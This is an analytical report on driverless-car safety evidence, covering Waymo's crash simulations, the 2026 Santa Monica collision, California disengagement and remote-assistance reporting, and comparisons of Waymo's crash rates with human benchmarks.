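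In each crash, the initiator was the road user who first did something unexpected, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic, and the responder was the one who had to react. If a driver had been speeding, Waymo's car drove at its normal speed instead, and the researchers shifted its starting point so that it would still collide with the other party if neither reacted. They also simulated sensor delays and assumed that the other party would do nothing to avoid the crash, both of which made the test harder.

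| Role of Waymo's car | Simulations | Avoided by ordinary driving | Avoided by an emergency manoeuvre | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided every crash when it was in the initiator's role and 82 percent when it was in the responder's. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit its car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) also reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of all 20 simulated crashes with pedestrians or cyclists. Claims Journal (2021) quotes Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research and a co-author of the paper, as saying that the study "helps validate" the company's belief that replacing human drivers can make roads safer.

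The 100 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Waymo's software doesn't run red lights or exceed the speed limit, so it was unlikely to start these crashes the way the original drivers did. A sober driver who obeyed the law would also have avoided many of them.

The sample also contains only situations in which at least one person had failed. If people routinely cope with a situation that Waymo's software gets wrong, there is no fatal human crash to reconstruct, so the study can't detect the weakness. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a driverless fleet might have its own kinds of crashes and that their results are not a comprehensive estimate of safety. All the roads were dry, and faster roads were left out. The study also excluded places where the layout had changed since the crash, so it did not test how the software drives with an out-of-date map.

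### The same crashes with an attentive driver

The 2022 study examined how much of this success an attentive person could have matched. It left out the three rear-end collisions that Waymo's car could do nothing about, leaving 36 responder cases. In 20 of these, Waymo's car had avoided the conflict without an emergency manoeuvre. For the other 16, the researchers reran the simulation and let the reference driver take over when the conflict began.

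Waymo's software avoided 12 of the 16 collisions and the reference driver 10. Both avoided all seven that involved pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming vehicles. In the other nine conflicts, all at intersections, the software avoided five collisions and the reference driver three. The six collisions that the reference driver failed to avoid, which include the software's four, all involved someone turning left across the car's path. In three of those six, the reference driver hadn't begun to brake or steer by impact. The researchers estimated that the software reduced the risk of serious injury in the 16 conflicts by 93 percent compared with the real crashes, and the reference driver by 84 percent.

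The software avoided only two more of the 16 collisions than the attentive human driver, a difference that chance could easily explain. The injury estimates are stronger evidence because the software did better in all six of the hardest cases, mainly by reacting earlier.

Careful driving beforehand prevented 20 of the 36 crashes, and the reactions of an attentive person would have prevented another 10. Waymo's faster reactions prevented only two more. Police had recorded many of the original drivers as impaired, so the software's advantage over them is mostly the advantage a good driver would have over a bad one.

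The reference driver took over at the speed of Waymo's car, so the comparison covers only the emergency, not how each would have approached it. In one case this made the reference driver's result worse than the real crash. The real driver had been travelling slightly below the speed limit, while the reference driver started at Waymo's speed, exactly at the limit, and didn't react in time to slow down.

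### The collision in Santa Monica

The same limitation matters in a real collision. On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

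The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked to its front and quickly crossed the road behind the fourth, a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services.

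The NTSB's account does not include an impact speed. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If Waymo's car brakes as hard as the reference driver, it needs to start braking only about a quarter of a second earlier to account for the difference between 14 and 6 mph. A pedestrian is much less likely to suffer a serious injury at the lower speed, and few people could reliably brake that much earlier.

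However, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A careful driver might have recognised the danger and slowed down before the child was visible. Waymo's comparison can't test this, because the human driver in it also arrives at 17 mph.

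A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. If the attentive driver needs 0.63 seconds to respond, the shortest time the rear-end formula allows, then a driver who approached at 17 mph and hit the girl at 14 mph must have been about seven metres away when she appeared. The table keeps that distance and response time fixed and changes only the approach speed. It ignores the girl's movement.

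| Approach speed | What happens to an attentive human driver |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her before starting to brake |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops about half a metre short |

Slowing by four miles an hour would therefore have helped this driver more than Waymo's faster reaction. The calculation also supports Waymo in one respect, since a person driving at the speed limit would have hit the girl at full speed, and Waymo's car was going 8 mph below the limit. Neither agency's account includes the speed at which people usually drive past that queue, so we can't tell whether a typical driver would have done better or worse. The accounts show only that Waymo's car reacted well once the girl was visible. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account.

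### How good are models of human drivers?

Waymo's 14 mph figure is a prediction about a hypothetical human driver, so its reliability depends on the model behind it. United Nations Regulation 157, which applies to cars that keep their lane by themselves on European highways, already contains two similar models of a "competent and careful" driver. They help regulators decide which crashes a person could have prevented.

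In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in front of the driver. The recordings came from the same American volunteers whose driving Waymo had used. They replaced the driver's braking in each reconstructed event with braking timed by a model. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

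One model braked half a second later than the human drivers in the median case, and it crashed three times. Its reaction starts only when the other vehicle is more than 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, and it always brakes 1.15 seconds after that, however abruptly the vehicle cuts in. All three crashes involved vehicles that moved sideways quickly. The other model had no crashes, but it braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans in the median case and more than two seconds earlier in five events. It once braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away.

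A self-driving system could therefore outperform the first model and still crash where attentive people don't. Even careful people might fail to meet the second model's standard. The test slightly favours the human drivers because the researchers chose only events in which the person had avoided a crash, but that doesn't explain why the two models differ so much.

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found similar problems in a larger set of simulations. In 3,620 cut-in scenarios, a driver model from the same regulation had 349 collisions, some of them because the other vehicle hit it from the side. A model based on formal rules for safe distances had 266 collisions. Some models braked too late because they did not account for the vehicle ahead slowing down.

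Olleja and colleagues recommend that regulators consider Waymo's surprise-based model, which responds faster when danger develops faster, as people do, but they didn't test it themselves. They also aren't entirely independent of the company, since one of them, Markkula, worked with Waymo's researchers on a simulator study of how people avoid collisions. In that study, *Looking for an out* (2025), Johnson, Engström and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly measured when drivers react, and they examine which manoeuvre drivers choose and how they carry it out.

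The choice of manoeuvre matters most when an early reaction could be the wrong one. If an oncoming car drifts into your lane, its driver may steer back, and swerving at once could put you in the car's path. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) reports that drivers in such conflicts typically notice the danger, wait and then respond. Counting that wait as slowness in a benchmark would misjudge them. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* reports that existing models don't capture the choice, timing and execution of evasive manoeuvres together across different kinds of conflict, and proposes a new model meant to do so.

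### Fast reactions to a misunderstood scene

The claim that consistent reactions make self-driving systems more reliable holds up fairly well in emergencies that are easy to interpret, such as a child running out from behind a car. Waymo's system did at least as well as a modelled attentive driver in Chandler and, if Waymo's figures are right, better in Santa Monica. It also reacts that way late at night or at the end of a long shift, when many people wouldn't. However, most of the evidence comes from Waymo and covers a small number of conflicts.

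All 16 of the Chandler conflicts involved pedestrians, cyclists or other vehicles doing something dangerous but easy to interpret. A driving system has classes for these road users and many examples of how they move, so it can detect a conflict as soon as one of them departs from its expected path. The outcome then depends on how quickly the system reacts.

If the software misreads the scene, it may never detect a conflict, and then fast braking can't help. A false alarm can make the car brake hard for something harmless, such as an empty plastic bag, and the driver behind may hit the car. Faster hardware can give the system more time to check before it has to act, but this helps only if the extra information leads to the right interpretation.

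Waymo's reference driver can't measure this kind of failure. To calculate its response time, people must first specify what a driver would expect in that type of conflict, what would count as a surprise and when the surprise began. When a construction worker slowly turns a stop sign around, there is no moment when a surprise begins. The car may have ten seconds to decide, and reacting a quarter of a second sooner doesn't help if it mistakes the sign for a permanent one.

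## Disengagement reports and requests for remote help

When a self-driving car misreads an unusual scene, it usually doesn't crash. During testing, the safety driver takes over, and in a driverless taxi, the software may stop the car and send a question to remote staff. Records of these events could reveal weaknesses that crash statistics miss. California has collected records of safety-driver takeovers since 2014, but companies keep most records of requests for remote help secret.

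### What California counted

Until April 2026, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because of a detected failure or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. It had a similar rule for driverless test cars.

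In practice, each company had to judge whether safety had required the driver to step in. The California DMV has described the rule in two incompatible ways. It originally explained that companies should not report "each common or routine disengagement", as quoted in WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, it wrote that the old rule had covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

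Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) pointed out that companies applied the rule differently. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared the companies' disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with their crash reports and found some disengagements only in the crash reports.

### The latest figures and the trend

Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's robotaxi plans, published figures for three companies that drove about half of those miles.

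| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove about 1,700 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to Claims Journal, and its figure has since risen about 36-fold. Waymo's rose from 5,600 miles to 11,000 in the reports that Robohub covered in 2019, and has since risen to 19,234. Nuro's fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

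Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, counted about 39,000 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022. The last column of the next table is calculated from their annual totals.

| Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,888,593 | 18,344 | 157 |
| 2020 | 1,986,361 | 6,934 | 286 |
| 2021 | 4,091,517 | 4,709 | 869 |
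| 2022 | 5,105,949 | 8,303 | 615 |

These averages depend heavily on which companies were testing. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz together had 61 percent of the disengagements, while Waymo had less than 3 percent. If the first three companies had stopped testing, the average would have improved sharply without any change in any company's software.

### Why miles per disengagement can't rank systems

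Zoox's figure is three times as high as Waymo's, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Although Zoox had only 20 disengagements, its underlying average is probably between 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, well above Waymo's. But the gap doesn't show that Zoox's software is three times as reliable. The California DMV warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

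Comparing two companies' disengagement figures could be very misleading if, for example, Company A tested on busy city streets and told its safety drivers to take over whenever they had doubts, while Company B tested on quiet suburban roads and told its drivers to wait before taking over.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| A doubtful situation occurs every | 100 miles | 1,000 miles |
| The safety driver takes over in | 1 in 2 of them | 1 in 10 of them |
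| Miles per disengagement | 200 | 10,000 |
| Without a safety driver, a crash would follow in | 1 in 5,000 doubtful situations | 1 in 200 doubtful situations |
| Miles per crash without a safety driver | 500,000 | 200,000 |

Company B looks 50 times better than Company A by disengagement rate, but without safety drivers its cars would crash two and a half times as often as Company A's, even though they drive on easier roads. Almost none of Company A's disengagements prevented a crash.

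The figure can also change without any change to the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that disengagements may become less frequent because drivers have come to trust the car.

The figure can even fall because a company has made progress. Suppose a company drove a million test miles on familiar routes, with 50 disengagements, and 100,000 miles on new routes, with 200. Its average would be 4,400 miles per disengagement. If it then opened a driverless commercial service on the familiar routes, those miles would no longer count, because companies didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits. The report would cover only the new routes, and the average would drop to 500. Nuro's decline may reflect worse software, harder tests or a different way of counting, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

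California's disengagement reports now leave out far more of Waymo's miles than they include. Waymo's fleet drives more miles without a driver in one week than the company reported to California for a whole year of testing. According to Waymo, about 150 million of its rider-only miles up to June 2026 were in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

These problems also undermine comparisons with human crash rates. After the 2016 reports, WonderHowTo suggested that Waymo might be close to the safety of an average driver, since only some of its disengagements were safety-critical. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about six crashes in the 3.35 million miles in Waymo's 2025 figures. Waymo's test cars would match that rate if one in 27 of their disengagements had prevented such a crash, not counting any crashes that still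 happened. For Zoox, the share would be one in nine, and for Nuro about one in 800.

The reports don't include the actual shares, so readers can't complete the comparison. A company can estimate its own share by replaying each disengagement in a simulator to see what would have happened, and Robohub reports that Google did this. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated road users react.

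### What companies gave as causes

*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) used a language model to sort the descriptions in disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers initiated more than 80 percent of the disengagements. More than 75 percent of the disengagements resulted from errors in perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control.

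Kohanpour and colleagues found a different mix in the later reports:

| Cause | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 38.6 percent |
| Planning | 17.4 percent |
| Environment and other road users | 16.2 percent |
| Control | 15.9 percent |
| Perception | 9.7 percent |
| Hardware and software | 2.2 percent |

The category "operator takeover" shows that the driver acted, but not why. Planning, control and perception account for 70 percent of the other cases, close to the earlier study's result. Planning errors were almost twice as common as perception errors.

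*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) grouped the 2023 reports by their wording. More than half described decisions by the car that departed from expected safe behaviour. This is weak support for Wagner and colleagues' view that deciding what to do is now harder than perceiving the scene, because a safety driver sees the car begin a bad manoeuvre, not any sensor error that led to it. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes, a wrong route may come from faulty planning software or from inaccurate sensor data, and the public reports don't contain enough information to tell which.

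Disengagements followed by a crash had different causes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* identified 41 of them and attributed none to a perception, hardware or software problem. Safety drivers may have caught most of those problems in time, leaving crashes with other causes, such as reckless driving by someone else. This is reassuring about supervised testing, but it doesn't show what the same problems would lead to in a car without a safety driver.

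The most useful information about rare situations would be how often each kind of failure repeats. In Koopman's example, a developer can tell from the number of one-off failures whether fixing them one by one is working. The California data can't be used this way, because the DMV never required standard terms for causes and a label like "planning" covers thousands of different situations.

### What changed in April 2026

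The California DMV ended disengagement reporting under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, saying the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists what companies must submit instead.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
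| System failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, if a person must be ready to take over |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Immobilised vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly |

The first monthly reports were due on August 26 and the first quarterly ones on September 30. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent.

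The system-failure report is the closest replacement for the old count. A company must report a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, so having cautious safety drivers no longer makes a company look worse. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* also lists nine standard causes for companies to choose from, including software, weather, construction and the actions of other road users.

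But the new definition may exclude some of the most informative failures. If every component works but the car mistakes a construction worker's sign for a permanent one, it isn't clear that anything has malfunctioned. The old rule covered this case whenever safety required the driver to take over. The industry had argued for the narrower definition, partly to avoid reporting routine deactivations.

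The hard-braking reports could cover some of this gap, but only on faster roads. Under the rule the DMV proposed in February, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The road's speed limit must also be 35 mph or higher, which excludes school zones and many city streets.

For driverless fleets, the most important addition is the count of immobilised vehicles, since a car that can't interpret a scene will often stop. The count also covers commercial services, which the disengagement reports left out. But the DMV's definition refers to manual intervention, such as someone driving the car away, so a car that stops, gets advice from remote staff and continues on its own probably doesn't count.

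### Records kept by Tesla owners

Neither the old reports nor the new ones cover Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in customers' cars, because California excludes systems that need constant human supervision. Some owners log their own interventions and publish averages for each software version. These records cover ordinary trips in many places, so they are useful for finding faults to investigate. As measurements, they have the same weaknesses as the California data and additional ones.

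Volunteers choose whether to take part, when to switch the system on and which interventions to call critical. Enthusiasts may be more forgiving of the system's mistakes than other drivers, while someone who has just been frightened may be more eager to record it. Owners also learn where the software performs badly and take over before they get there, so a recurring fault can disappear from the log without being fixed. The mix of volunteers also changes between versions, because the first people to install an update aren't typical of those who install it later.

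Volunteers also log too few miles on each version to measure how often rare events happen. If they drive 20,000 miles on a new version without a critical intervention, the rule of three excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 6,700 miles. An average American drives that far in roughly half a year. Comparing versions may therefore reveal a big change in everyday driving, but it provides almost no information about situations that a driver meets once in a lifetime.

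### How a driverless car gets help

A car without a safety driver has nobody to disengage the system, so the closest equivalent is a request for remote assistance. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about remote assistance. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

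*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote assistants at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The assistants provide information, for example about an unusual road closure, and the truck acts on it only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

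According to Motional's reply, when its car meets an ambiguous situation, such as unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, it stops safely and sends a request with a proposed plan. A remote assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and won't carry out the plan if it detects something in the way. If remote help doesn't solve the problem, Motional can send someone to the car.

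Waymo's cars often keep driving while they wait for a remote agent to answer. According to Waymo's reply, a car may send a request even when it could proceed confidently, and it resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an agent answers. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

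Tesla allows its staff more control. In its reply, Tesla says operators can change a robotaxi's path, move it slightly forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. They can take over only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph but has used it only in training.

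### How often they ask

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles request remote help and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give the frequency, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called these figures trade secrets, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that they weren't comparable between companies and could mislead.

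Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half the agents are in the Philippines.

With this ratio, agents can't be watching every car, but we can infer almost nothing about how often cars request help. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, while the fleet drives 4 million miles. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer one for every three miles driven. If they spent a tenth of their time on requests, they could answer one every 28 miles. Either rate would be far higher than the disengagement rate in Waymo's tests, but the two can't be compared directly because a request may be about something as minor as a dirty seat.

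Waymo also says that requests per mile have fallen substantially, but gives no numbers. Only Motional gives figures on what the requests are about. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. Motional attributes the decline to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres.

That would be good evidence of a fleet learning to handle unusual situations, but a share can be misleading without a total. Suppose that over some distance in 2022 there were 90 requests about obstacles and 10 about other things. If the other requests stayed at 10, a drop in the obstacle share to 6 percent would mean that obstacles now cause less than one request over the same distance. But if obstacles still caused 90, the share would also drop to 6 percent if other requests rose to about 1,400. The first explanation is much more plausible,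 and the true decline is probably closer to it, but the total number of requests would show how large the decline was.

Markey's office also criticises delays in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. When a car has stopped to wait for advice, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than whether the agent understands the scene and whether the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives.

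### Does asking for help count against the machine?

Critics can argue that if cars need to call people for help in unusual situations, their software isn't more reliable than people in those situations. If a person works out what the scene means, the car's success there isn't evidence that its software can do so. Markey's office similarly argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy.

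Remote help also brings back some of the human weaknesses that driverless cars are supposed to remove. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and Waymo tests 45 percent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. Assistants can also make mistakes. In Austin, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The car is supposed to reject unsafe advice, but it may have requested help because its software couldn't interpret the scene.

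Companies can reply that recognising a doubtful situation is part of driving well. A person who reaches a flooded road may stop and ask a police officer, and we wouldn't call that driver unreliable. The car remains responsible for avoiding collisions while it waits, so a slow answer delays the trip without making it less safe, provided that the car has stopped somewhere safe. Each answer can also improve the software. Motional says that paths its staff review can become training data for the whole fleet, so one answer may prevent many later requests.

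Both arguments have merit because they are about different claims. Help from remote staff counts when judging whether a driverless service gets its passengers through unusual situations safely, since the staff are part of the service. But to test whether a machine copes better than a person because it has more data and consistent reactions, every case that a person resolved has to be left out.

Remote help also works only when the software detects that it needs help. Suppose a fleet meets 100 unusual scenes. The cars handle 60 correctly, request help in 35 and make errors without requesting help in the other 5. Even perfect remote assistants can correct only the 35. If an update reduces the requests to 20, the cars may have learned to handle 15 more scenes, or they may now mishandle some of them without requesting help. A falling request rate is therefore good news only if errors without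 a request aren't rising, and companies would have to publish both figures to show that.

The staffing ratio also depends on the cars needing help at different times. If a power cut led 1,000 of Waymo's cars to send requests at once, and each took 30 seconds, 70 free agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. In practice, some agents would already be busy, and unfamiliar scenes would take longer to assess. Meanwhile, the waiting cars could be blocking junctions or fire engines, whereas a human driver at a dark traffic light doesn't have to wait for remote help.

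## Crash rates of driverless fleets and human drivers

Companies can keep requests for remote help secret, but NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires them to report certain crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system. The order also covers supervised driver assistance, as Espeland (2026) notes in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*. Companies must file a report if the automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash.

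The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily but other companies don't, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The best evidence on driverless crash rates is therefore about Waymo.

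### Making the two sides comparable

Until June 2025, the order required reports of almost any physical contact, so a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. In about 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported.

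Comparing these two kinds of record directly would make driverless cars look much worse than they are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared self-driving cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found between 14 and 64 crashes per million miles, depending on the group. The police-reported rate for all drivers in the area is about 2.4 per million miles. Supervised test cars crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers, so the result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

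Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, because these are recorded more reliably for both its cars and human drivers. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably understate human crash rates slightly.

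The two rates must also count the same thing. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts how often one of its cars is involved in a crash, so it compares this with how often human-driven vehicles are. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so a fleet that crashed as often as the average driver would appear to crash about 1.7 times as often as human drivers if measured against it.

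Location makes an even bigger difference. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company uses crash and mileage data for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis drive unusually often at those hours, comparing them with the human average understates their advantage.

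The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a lamp post. Police data also leave out human-driven vehicles that contribute to a crash without contact, so the rule is fair, but the comparison misses some of the harm that a badly placed car can cause.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The reviewers didn't assess the larger figures Waymo has published since, but the company lists the federal report number of every crash it counts, so other researchers can check the figures.

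### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

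Three crashes is a small number, but it is so far below 58 that luck can't explain the difference. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is probably between 85 and 99 percent. The figures for single cities are much less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

The benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. If an attentive, sober driver had a third fewer injury crashes than average, as IIHS's 2020 estimate suggests, Waymo's rate would still be 73 percent lower than that driver's. This rough calculation suggests that constant attention accounts for less than half of Waymo's advantage. Careful driving probably accounts for more, as it did in the Chandler simulations.

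Waymo also divides the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
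| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Usually the other driver runs into the Waymo car, and even perfect software can't always prevent a crash caused by an inattentive driver. In the two-vehicle crashes that IIHS studied, Waymo's driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead in two front-to-rear collisions and were the vehicle ahead in 13.

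The cars might also help cause such collisions by braking abruptly. If so, other drivers should run into them more often than into human-driven cars. IIHS found that they did so 40 percent less often per mile, although with only 13 cases the true rate could be as high as the rate for human-driven cars.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, using federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, and then removed incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash.

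For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged from the operator's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these over 50 million miles.

| City | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
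|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The press release gives the difference in Austin as 4 percent, apparently because of rounding. The figure has little meaning because it comes from two crashes in 0.56 million miles. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

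San Francisco, by contrast, had 25 crashes in 16 million miles, enough for a rough estimate. By the same kind of calculation, the reduction was probably between 4 and 58 percent. Waymo's own data show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from counting different crashes. Teoh and colleagues' 68 percent reduction includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, they found a reduction of 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. Their data also end in 2024, when Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the miles it has now.

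The choice of human benchmark affects the result more in San Francisco. The next table compares the two estimates of injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. The middle column leaves out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which Teoh and colleagues didn't use.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
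| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are close, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is still more than three times IIHS's. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself, where streets are denser. Waymo's benchmark should be fairer, but it relies on the company's method of weighting areas by risk. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was still 76 percent below IIHS's lower benchmark.

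The official mileage estimate for human drivers in San Francisco may also be wrong. It rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, while the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting. With the 2023 mileage, Waymo's crash rate in 2024 would be 46 percent below the human rate instead of 31 percent.

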